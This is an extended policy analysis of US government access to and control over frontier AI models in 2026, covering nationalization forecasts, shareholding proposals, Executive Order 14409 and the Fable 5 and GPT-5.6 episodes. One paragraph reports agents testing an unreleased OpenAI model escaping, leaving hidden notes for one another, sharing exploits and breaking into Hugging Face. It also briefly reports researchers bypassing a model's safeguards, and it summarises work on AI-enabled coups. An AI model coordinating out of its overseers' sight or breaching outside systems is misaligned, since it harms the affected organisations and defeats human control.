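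Access could also reduce takeovers while increasing state control overall. In another invented example, officials without access take over in 30 cases out of 100 and impose lighter conditions in 10. With access, they take over in 20 and impose lighter conditions in 50. Takeovers fall, but cases with some form of state control rise from 40 to 70. This could be why the Cairo Review treats visibility as the first stage of growing state control but also warns that losing it could trigger something worse.

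### What if officials want the model?

The main objection to this view is that informed officials may want a dangerous ability more than they fear it. In that case *E* could be higher than *L*, and access would increase the risk even if officials would have learned about the ability anyway.

There is some evidence for this. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organizations. The officials gave security as their reason, but one source said the extra users would take up computing power and could hamper the government's own use of the model. Anthropic denied the claim about computing power. If the source was right, officials were trying to limit other customers partly to protect their own supply.

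Access can also bring restrictions. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), the government's terms would reportedly limit use of a model by a company's own employees during the 30-day review. That could make internal use safer, but it would also let a voluntary test interrupt the company's research.

Supporters can reply that a government will usually try to buy a model it wants. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing government-wide use of Mythos while other officials were still trying to shut the company out. Two weeks later, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that agencies were testing the model and that the White House had begun to repair the relationship. Parts of the government had become friendlier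 to Anthropic because they wanted Mythos. Buying also keeps the company's engineers at work on the next model, whereas a seizure might drive them away.

This reply is persuasive as long as the company is willing to sell on terms the government accepts. The second Axios article also quotes a warning that regulating AI companies by contract gives "a huge amount of power" to the agency that negotiates the contract. Military dependence is another of the Cairo Review's four triggers, because a government that relies on a model for cyber operations will want guaranteed access and the right to overrule the developer. Bargaining could therefore keep the risk low at first but raise it later if an agency came to depend on a model and the company then refused a new use.

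## The view that state control is coming anyway, or is wanted

Some people think the state will take control of frontier AI regardless of what officials have seen of companies' internal models, because no government will leave such a powerful technology in private hands while a rival country is building it too. Events can show whether they are right. Others think the state ought to take control, which depends on whether a government would handle powerful AI more safely and fairly than companies do. A person can hold either view without the other, and someone who expects state control may dread it.

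### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He argued that no government would leave that to a startup, and that companies couldn't protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence services without government help. He expected officials to be slow to take the subject seriously and then to move very fast, much as they did when Covid spread in early 2020.

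Access to internal models hardly matters in this account. Officials change their minds because AI is visibly improving and China is trying to catch up, and they could see both without that access. Denying it would gain a company some time at most.

Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for arrangements short of formal nationalization. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. This makes his forecast more plausible but harder to test, because a large enough defense contract might seem to fulfill it. A reasonable test is whether the government directs the main line of research and decides who works on it.

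Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied later that summer in the Convergence Analysis essay *Soft Nationalization*. They agreed that national security concerns would draw the government in, but expected it to stop short of ownership in nearly every case. The industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people. Some of its laboratories were so closely tied to companies like Google that a buyer would have to separate them from a much larger business. Many officials also believe that competition keeps the United States ahead of China, so merging the companies could end that lead.

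Their most persuasive reason is that the government can usually get what it wants through measures short of full nationalization. If it wants to keep a model away from China, an export rule is enough. If it wants a say over large decisions, it can ask for a golden share, which carries a veto. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine such measures as their worries grew and to nationalize fully only as a last resort. Even in their most extreme scenario, set in 2035, the government takes over only one company, a biotech startup whose AI turns out to make it easy to design viruses aimed at particular groups of people. The government buys the whole startup, takes on its staff and keeps the technology for itself, but the rest of the AI industry stays private.

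The obstacles they list would matter less to a badly frightened government. Lawsuits, high prices and lost competition are good reasons not to nationalize an ordinary industry, but an administration might accept all three if it believed that superintelligence was a year away and that whoever built it would dominate the world. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore more about how alarmed officials will become than about what the law and the budget allow.

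### How the forecasts look in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's deadline hasn't passed, but the government has not yet merged the laboratories or taken over their research. It has also made some recent moves toward using several suppliers rather than building one national project. The Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after their dispute over military use, according to Fortune (2026). It promised not to depend on a single AI provider again.

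The price of a takeover has also gone up. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about a quarter of annual federal spending. Thousands of new shareholders would also have a reason to sue over a seizure.

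Cheng and Katzke's forecast fits the record better so far. The government has asked for early access to models, restricted exports of two models for a few weeks, and influenced the timing of releases. It has also discussed minority shareholdings. These measures all resemble ones on Cheng and Katzke's 2024 list and fall well short of ownership.

This evidence doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he expected a late surge, and 2026 might look like this even if he is right. Moments of real alarm would provide more useful evidence. The closest example so far is the June export order against Anthropic, which didn't change the company's ownership. This favors Cheng and Katzke, but only weakly, because it is a single mild episode.

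Some people in the industry think some kind of government intervention is obvious. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune, said anyone betting on these companies should have expected it. He said a company that spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people will attract the government's interest.

He may be right that the state will intervene, but that is a much weaker claim than saying access makes no difference, because access could still affect which kind of control arrives and when. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during talks with the administration before it released its newest models in July (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He gave no details, but informed officials can ask for narrow changes where uninformed ones might impose a ban. People who say that access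 alters only the form and timing of control are conceding a good deal, since the forms range from a requested change to a federal takeover.

Fear of China could lead the government to take over an AI laboratory, or to leave it alone so that it can work faster. In June 2026 President Trump said the United States was leading everybody in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. He was talking about sharing the profits with the public, and he didn't propose that the government run the companies.

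### The case for public ownership

People who want public ownership have very different worries. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), published in November, the journalist Spencer Ackerman describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few "oligarchs" and calls the matter a question of sovereignty, of who governs. He argues that the owners should get nothing for their companies. To take the companies over, he suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

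Ackerman was partly correcting readers who had taken an earlier column as a proposal for a bailout. One of them had pointed out that France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. Whether the state pays makes a great difference to the politics, because paying full price for a laboratory makes its investors rich, and paying nothing probably leads to years in court.

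Ackerman also objects to the laboratories' secrecy. Some AI researchers say their own products might kill everyone, but most people can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether the researchers are building an "extinction machine" or helping to inflate share prices. He treats this as one more reason to distrust the owners. It is also an argument for letting the public, rather than a few cleared officials, see inside.

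Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) make a calmer, more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that the two companies may be useful to society without ever being good investments. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months. Competing models perform much alike, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. If the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders argue, the government should "catch the companies as they fall" by nationalizing them.

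It would then split them in two: national laboratories, overseen by Congress, would develop the models, and public utilities would run the computers, as local and regional bodies now supply water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders point to the public AI laboratories of Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and to a federal research budget of about $200 billion a year that arguably has a gap in frontier AI. Public laboratories could publish how their models work, refuse advertising money and aim at useful products instead of AGI.

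Schneier and Sanders's condition has not been met in Anthropic's case, given what investors paid for its shares in November, though share prices can fall and they said the timing was unclear. Staffing is a harder problem for their plan, which would bring pay into line with the civil service and let unhappy employees leave. Google and xAI would presumably hire many of the best researchers, and the government would own two laboratories that no longer led the field. That may not matter if the aim is a dependable public service, but it matters a lot if the aim is to control the most dangerous models, which would then be elsewhere.

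### Proposals for a public shareholding

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI industry. His bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), a company like Google would have to separate out its AI business so that the tax fell only on AI. The shares would go into a public fund that could never sell them or use its money for bailouts. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Sanders says the board could stop decisions that would put large numbers of people out of work.

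Altman has discussed giving the government a much smaller share of OpenAI, 5%, provided that every leading American developer gives the same. Tom's Hardware reported this in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, citing the Financial Times. The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth.

| Who proposed it | Share | How the government would get it | Estimated value |
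|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders | 50% | A compulsory one-time tax, paid in shares | $7 trillion across the industry |
| Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist | 50% | By force of law, with the shares going to citizens | No estimate |
| Sam Altman | 5% | Voluntary gifts from all leading developers | $42.6 billion from OpenAI alone |
| President Trump | Not specified | Voluntary deals | No estimate |

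Sanders promises about $1,000 a year for each American. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value every year, and 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the fund couldn't sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. If it owned half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund did. Sanders acknowledged that many of these companies don't make a profit. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

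Altman's version would pay very little. A 5% stake in OpenAI comes to about $125 in shares for each American, and a 5% annual payout on that would be roughly $6. Other companies' shares would raise the figure, but people would hardly notice the income unless the industry became many times more valuable. This gives some support to the investors who told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

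On June 5, 2026, Trump spoke favorably of the general idea, telling reporters that a partnership between the companies and the American public "would be a beautiful thing." People in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump*, which covered the remarks. His administration had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting grants into shares, and Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that it holds stakes of some kind in about 20 companies.

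Anthropic has stayed out of the talks, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the story in June. A month later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) relayed a similar account from Reuters. Altman's plan needs every leading developer to take part, so one refusal is a serious obstacle.

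None of these proposals was close to happening when it was last in the news. The talks with OpenAI were at a very early stage in early July, and it is unclear whether they continued after that month. Axios reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government was able to convert Intel's grants into shares because of a law on chip subsidies, which doesn't cover AI laboratories. Sanders's bill was always unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it faces the same January deadline as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill. Anthropic's stock market listing complicates a gift of shares, which would now come partly at the expense of public investors.

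Neither proposal grew out of anything officials had seen in an internal model. NOTUS found that Altman had first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before the June order on early access to models. Hope of a quicker approval could be part of the motive in July, since news of the 5% idea came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" to win favor. Sanders's reasons are jobs and the concentration of wealth, and his bill selects companies by their sales.

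### What a shareholding would do to oversight

A government that owns shares in a company might regulate it less strictly. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that the government would then have a financial reason to help the company grow. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that officials might hesitate to enforce safety rules that lowered the value of the government's stake.

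A shareholding can increase the government's control as an owner while weakening its control as a regulator. A 5% holder has little formal say in how a company trains its models, but an official deciding whether to delay a release would know that the delay might cost the Treasury billions. The conflict of interest would be worse if the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, because it could then profit from restricting Anthropic. Equal stakes in every company would remove the favoritism, but officials would still be reluctant to slow the industry down.

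Sanders's bill would give his fund half the votes in every large AI company, so it could probably outvote the other shareholders whenever they were divided. The companies would remain legally separate, but four members of the fund's seven-person board could set policy for all of them. They might use that power to stop a dangerous race or, equally, to help the president who appointed them.

### Would one government project be safer?

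The strongest reasons for putting frontier AI under one government-led project are better security and less racing between domestic developers. A state can supply guards, counterintelligence officers and carefully vetted staff, and one site is easier to protect than several. A single project would also have no domestic competitor, so it could stop for a month of safety tests without losing customers.

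Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined both reasons in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found neither convincing. Merging American laboratories would end the race between them but could intensify the one with China. More determined attacks might also offset the better protection, since a national project would be an obvious target. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralization, mostly because it would concentrate so much power.

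Katzke's forecast of soft nationalization made a full project sound unlikely, and he has also argued that one would be unwise. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), he and Gideon Futerman start from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A government that believes this has a reason to race, but racing is dangerous because a rival state that shares the belief has good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. The argument weakens if the advantage would be smaller or slower to arrive, but so does Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting a project.

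Part of the disagreement disappears once different risks are considered separately. Theft is a weakest-link problem, because a thief needs to succeed only once. To use invented numbers, if five companies each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project could have a 20% chance, twice that of any one company, and theft would still be less likely overall. The same reasoning applies to the risk that a reckless laboratory releases something catastrophic, because fewer projects mean fewer chances of failure.

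A single national project may protect better against theft but worse against abuse of power by its own leaders. If one of five companies tried to use its AI to seize political power, the government and the other four companies would have comparable systems to detect and resist it. With a single project, nobody outside it would have comparable systems.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why the leaders deserve attention. Seizing power illegally has always required the help of many people, such as soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will carry out unlawful orders. Some refuse, and coups fail as a result. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of that protection. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to one person, openly or secretly, or if only a small group, such as a company's executives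 or a head of state's inner circle, has access to the most powerful ones.

Aschenbrenner trusted the American constitution, with its courts, elections and military chain of command, more than a startup's internal rules. The comparison is fair. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days, which suggests that a company's formal checks can be weak.

But the constitution's checks need time and information. A court can't rule on a program it has never heard of, and members of Congress can't object to one that only a few of them are allowed to know about. A government AI project would be among the most secret programs in the country. It would also remove an existing check, the ability of a separate company to refuse. Anthropic was able to quarrel with the Pentagon over military use because it was not part of the government.

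Keeping the state ignorant and weak isn't a safe alternative. Lizka Vaintrob, also writing for Forethought, argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US government was adopting AI too slowly. A government that falls far behind the companies may be unable to oversee them or handle the emergencies their products cause, and may then rush to adopt AI in a crisis. Control would also fall by default to people in private companies, who would answer mainly to shareholders.

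The arguments against a single project are therefore stronger than the arguments against state involvement in general. A government can enforce security standards, inspect models and even own shares while several laboratories continue to compete. This protects less well against theft than a single project would, but it keeps other organizations that could notice, and perhaps stop, an abuse by any one company or by the president.

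### What this means for access

If access leads to state control, people who want state control have a reason to support access. Officials who have worked with internal models would be better prepared to run a public laboratory or to vote the public's shares sensibly. To these supporters, a safeguard that reassures companies, such as a purpose limit, could look like an obstacle because it would stop officials from using what they learned to plan a takeover.

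Cleared access still doesn't fit most of these proposals well. Ackerman, Senator Sanders, Schneier and Nathan Sanders all want decisions about AI to be publicly accountable, but cleared access informs a small number of officials who may not tell the public anything. It could keep the executive branch well informed without informing anyone else. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also want the most important models to be open and transparent, which is nearly the opposite of describing them in classified briefings.

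People who expect state control but fear it have a different reason to care about access. If they can't prevent state control, they can still try to influence who holds it and who oversees those people. If the NSA alone had access, only the company and the security agencies would know about the most powerful models. If congressional committees and a civilian tester also had access, more people would be in a position to object. It would be better to arrange this before a government depends on the models, because an administration that already controls a laboratory has little reason to let critics inspect the laboratory.

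## Whether voluntary access became control in the United States in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Within four weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn two models because of a government order, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at officials' request. This timing is consistent with the view that access leads to control, but also with other explanations, because officials had been alarmed about Mythos since April and, by June, had been testing some companies' models for nearly two years.

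### What the order provides

The part of the order that deals with frontier models takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register. It starts with a classified benchmark that tests how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing how its own model did. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone design a biological virus, but was no better than its rivals at hacking, would fall outside the order.

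The order doesn't define the access that developers can offer during the 30 days before a covered model goes to "other trusted partners". That access could be an afternoon of supervised queries or a copy of the weights.

Officials had earlier considered requiring government approval of new systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). David Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part "without delaying new model releases", but this turned out to be optimistic.

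The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order has no rule for settling disagreements, so the outcome depends on who has more leverage. Officials also have their own candidates, because another part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Developers get some protection in return, because the government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of these requirements to the agencies. They could write a purpose limit under "use", but nothing in the order expressly stops the NSA from applying what it learns in a review to its own operations. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research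 Service briefing for members of Congress, also warns that officials may ask participating companies more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that federal systems holding such details could attract hackers.

The order disclaims any licensing power, so officials can't cite it as authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't forbid them to restrict a model under another law. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Before the department used that power, Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without plausible statutory backing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the department required export licenses for two specific models, citing a statute.

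Finally, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Executive orders routinely include a clause to this effect, but it matters here because the arrangement depends on trust. A company whose secrets leaked during a review couldn't sue for a breach of the order, and a company that officials kept waiting for 45 days couldn't use the order to hold them to 30 days. Either company would need a signed agreement or another law.

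### Models that a company never plans to release

The order barely covers purely internal models. A developer can ask whether any model under development qualifies, regardless of its plans for the model. But the order ties the government's access to the date when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, and a model meant only for the company's own researchers has no such date. The developer could still offer the government access, but the order gives it no reason to.

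Agencies seem to have moved further from internal models in the framework they drew up over the summer. According to Fortune, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions saved during training. Testing near-final models makes sense for judging what criminals could do with a product, since an early version may lack the final abilities and safeguards, but it makes less sense for the dangers that Stix and colleagues describe, which could arise months before a launch.

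OpenAI's escaped agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company's security researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents used it to share partial exploits and hand off tasks. A review in the last 30 days before release could easily miss something like this. The final framework also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

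The export order of June 12 restricted internal use. It barred foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so an export order could stop a foreign researcher in San Francisco from using her own employer's model.

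### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for letting selected organizations use its best hacking models for defense.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

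Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a copy reported in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, and others doubted that it covers models used remotely.

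The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

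It is unclear how carefully the government weighed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government lifted its controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had first agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could bring the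 restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Those conditions probably matter more than the 18 days Fable 5 spent offline. They cover models Anthropic hadn't yet released, and Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for bringing the controls back and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that had just forced the model off the market, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

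### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is more useful for studying access because officials acted before the release. By June 26, the company had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

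OpenAI complied. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, or that only about 20 companies would get the model at first. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its announcement, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It added that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", but that accepting it for now was the best route to a wide release.

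The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and by July 7 the administration had given the company a "green light", according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described the preceding weeks as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Counting the previews, the government had access to the model for about six weeks before the public did, longer than the 30 days in the order.

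### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, which seems to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for. The order gave the clearinghouse the technical job of coordinating the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also help decide who gets new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays an account from two people familiar with the matter that the government would now have to explicitly approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for Daybreak, a similar program. The companies had previously made those choices themselves, although the White House had already objected to one plan to widen access to Mythos.

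The evidence for Gold Eagle's role is limited. Quartz (2026) cites only one person for the claim that a central body would decide on partners. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This denial doesn't fully address the report, since approving a list of partners is different from approving a release. If CNBC's report is right, Gold Eagle goes beyond the order, which has developers and officials choose partners together and gives the clearinghouse no role in that choice.

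### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished its model review framework on time, but it wouldn't describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through it the next day with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies had marked up an earlier draft, but at the meeting they couldn't scan or photograph the final version, so they had to rely largely on memory. Semafor reported concerns that companies that weren't at the meeting might decline to take part because they didn't know what they would be joining.

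Most of what the public knows comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials from several agencies would carry out the reviews and that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fortune reported that the framework targets closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, and the second could cover much more than the order's cyber threshold. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding open models. It also quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

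During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune reads this as a limit on the company's own staff. The phrase could mean something else, but if Fortune is right, this is the most intrusive term in the framework. A developer that lost a month of research to each voluntary review would have a reason to submit models as late as possible, or to keep using a slightly different, unsubmitted version.

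Tim Kosiba said on August 27 that the NSA wants access to "all the models." That goes well beyond the order, which offers access only to covered models and only if the developer agrees. Nextgov/FCW, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing program and that Kosiba didn't say which companies had joined. His remark isn't policy, but the NSA's director sets the threshold for covered models. The agency could therefore bring many more models into the program by lowering the threshold, and people outside the government might not know.

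### The position in December 2026

The framework stayed secret into the fall. The White House still hadn't released it on September 10 (CBS News, 2026). In mid-October, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

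On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also promised minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it cites the White House for this.

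Outside auditors could do some of the checking that officials do now, which might reduce the government's direct access to models, or they might report everything they find to the government. It is unclear whether the auditors will see internal models, or how the accord relates to the August framework. The accord isn't binding, but the June order wasn't either, and that gave companies little indication of what the government would do next.

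### Whether access caused the restrictions

GPT-5.6 provides the best evidence for a causal link between access and control. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before its release, so they could ask for a limited launch while no customer depended on it. Without the previews, officials might have learned of its abilities only at launch, and would then have had to accept the release or try to reverse it. OpenAI might have avoided any delay, or it might have suffered what Anthropic did two weeks earlier. Access probably made a restriction easier to request, but it may also have made the restriction milder, since at least some customers could use GPT-5.6 throughout.

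OpenAI's willingness to comply is weaker evidence that access led to control than it looks. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. But a company that had shown officials nothing would have had just as much reason to fear an export order, so that fear isn't an effect of access. OpenAI had also been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

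Fable 5 fits the theory less well. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing its safeguards with the US government and others, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. This account comes from one side, but if it is accurate, officials who had access approved the model, then changed course after an outside warning. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that companies besides Amazon had also raised the alarm. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so its researchers could have found the problem and told officials about it even if no government tester had seen Fable 5.

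The episode is nearly as hard to reconcile with the view that access prevents overreaction. Weeks of testing should have helped officials judge Amazon's report calmly, yet the order came three days after the launch. One possible reason is that the people who restricted the model were not the ones who had tested it. Lutnick seems to have worried about this later, since he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6 before it came out. Another possibility is that officials who had cleared Fable 5 felt exposed when someone found a flaw in it, and acted fast to protect themselves. There is no direct evidence for this second explanation, but it would support the argument that access makes officials feel responsible.

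The longer record counts against a simple link between access and control. If the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, none of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May had led to a known request to hold a model back. The risk could still be above zero. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of leading to such a request, 40 evaluations would produce none about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). But the record suggests that something besides access changed in the spring, and the obvious candidate is that models had become much better at hacking.

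The U.S. government had seen both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before release, so neither case shows what happens to a similar model that officials haven't examined. The closest comparison is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that matched or beat both on at least one independent benchmark in July. The government didn't restrict Kimi K3's release, but it had little leverage over a Chinese developer.

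### Pressure that produced more access

The clearest causal link in Anthropic's case is that control led to expanded access. On the day the controls ended, the company promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most important new models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. Lutnick's letter had made cooperation on future models a condition of the settlement.

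Some of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and it presented the wider offer partly as its own proposal. But it was also trying to get its main product back on sale, which gave it an obvious reason to make generous proposals.

Similar pressure may explain why companies were cooperating before the order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". So the threat of control may have led companies to give access, officials learned from that access which models to worry about, and the restrictions that followed led to offers of still more access. If so, an account that starts on June 2 misses that access was already partly a response to pressure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress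 consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the voluntary program, which would help show how voluntary the program is.

### Whether the government now licenses models

The White House denies that it approves releases. When Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for a release, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but this overstates the clause, which does not authorize such licensing but does not prohibit it either.

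Conner, by contrast, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now acts as a licensing body without a law from Congress. He says it determines what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them to the public. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He is more worried about this power being exercised in secret under a president who has used the government against his enemies. For example, officials could quietly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Conner wants Congress to set rules that courts can enforce.

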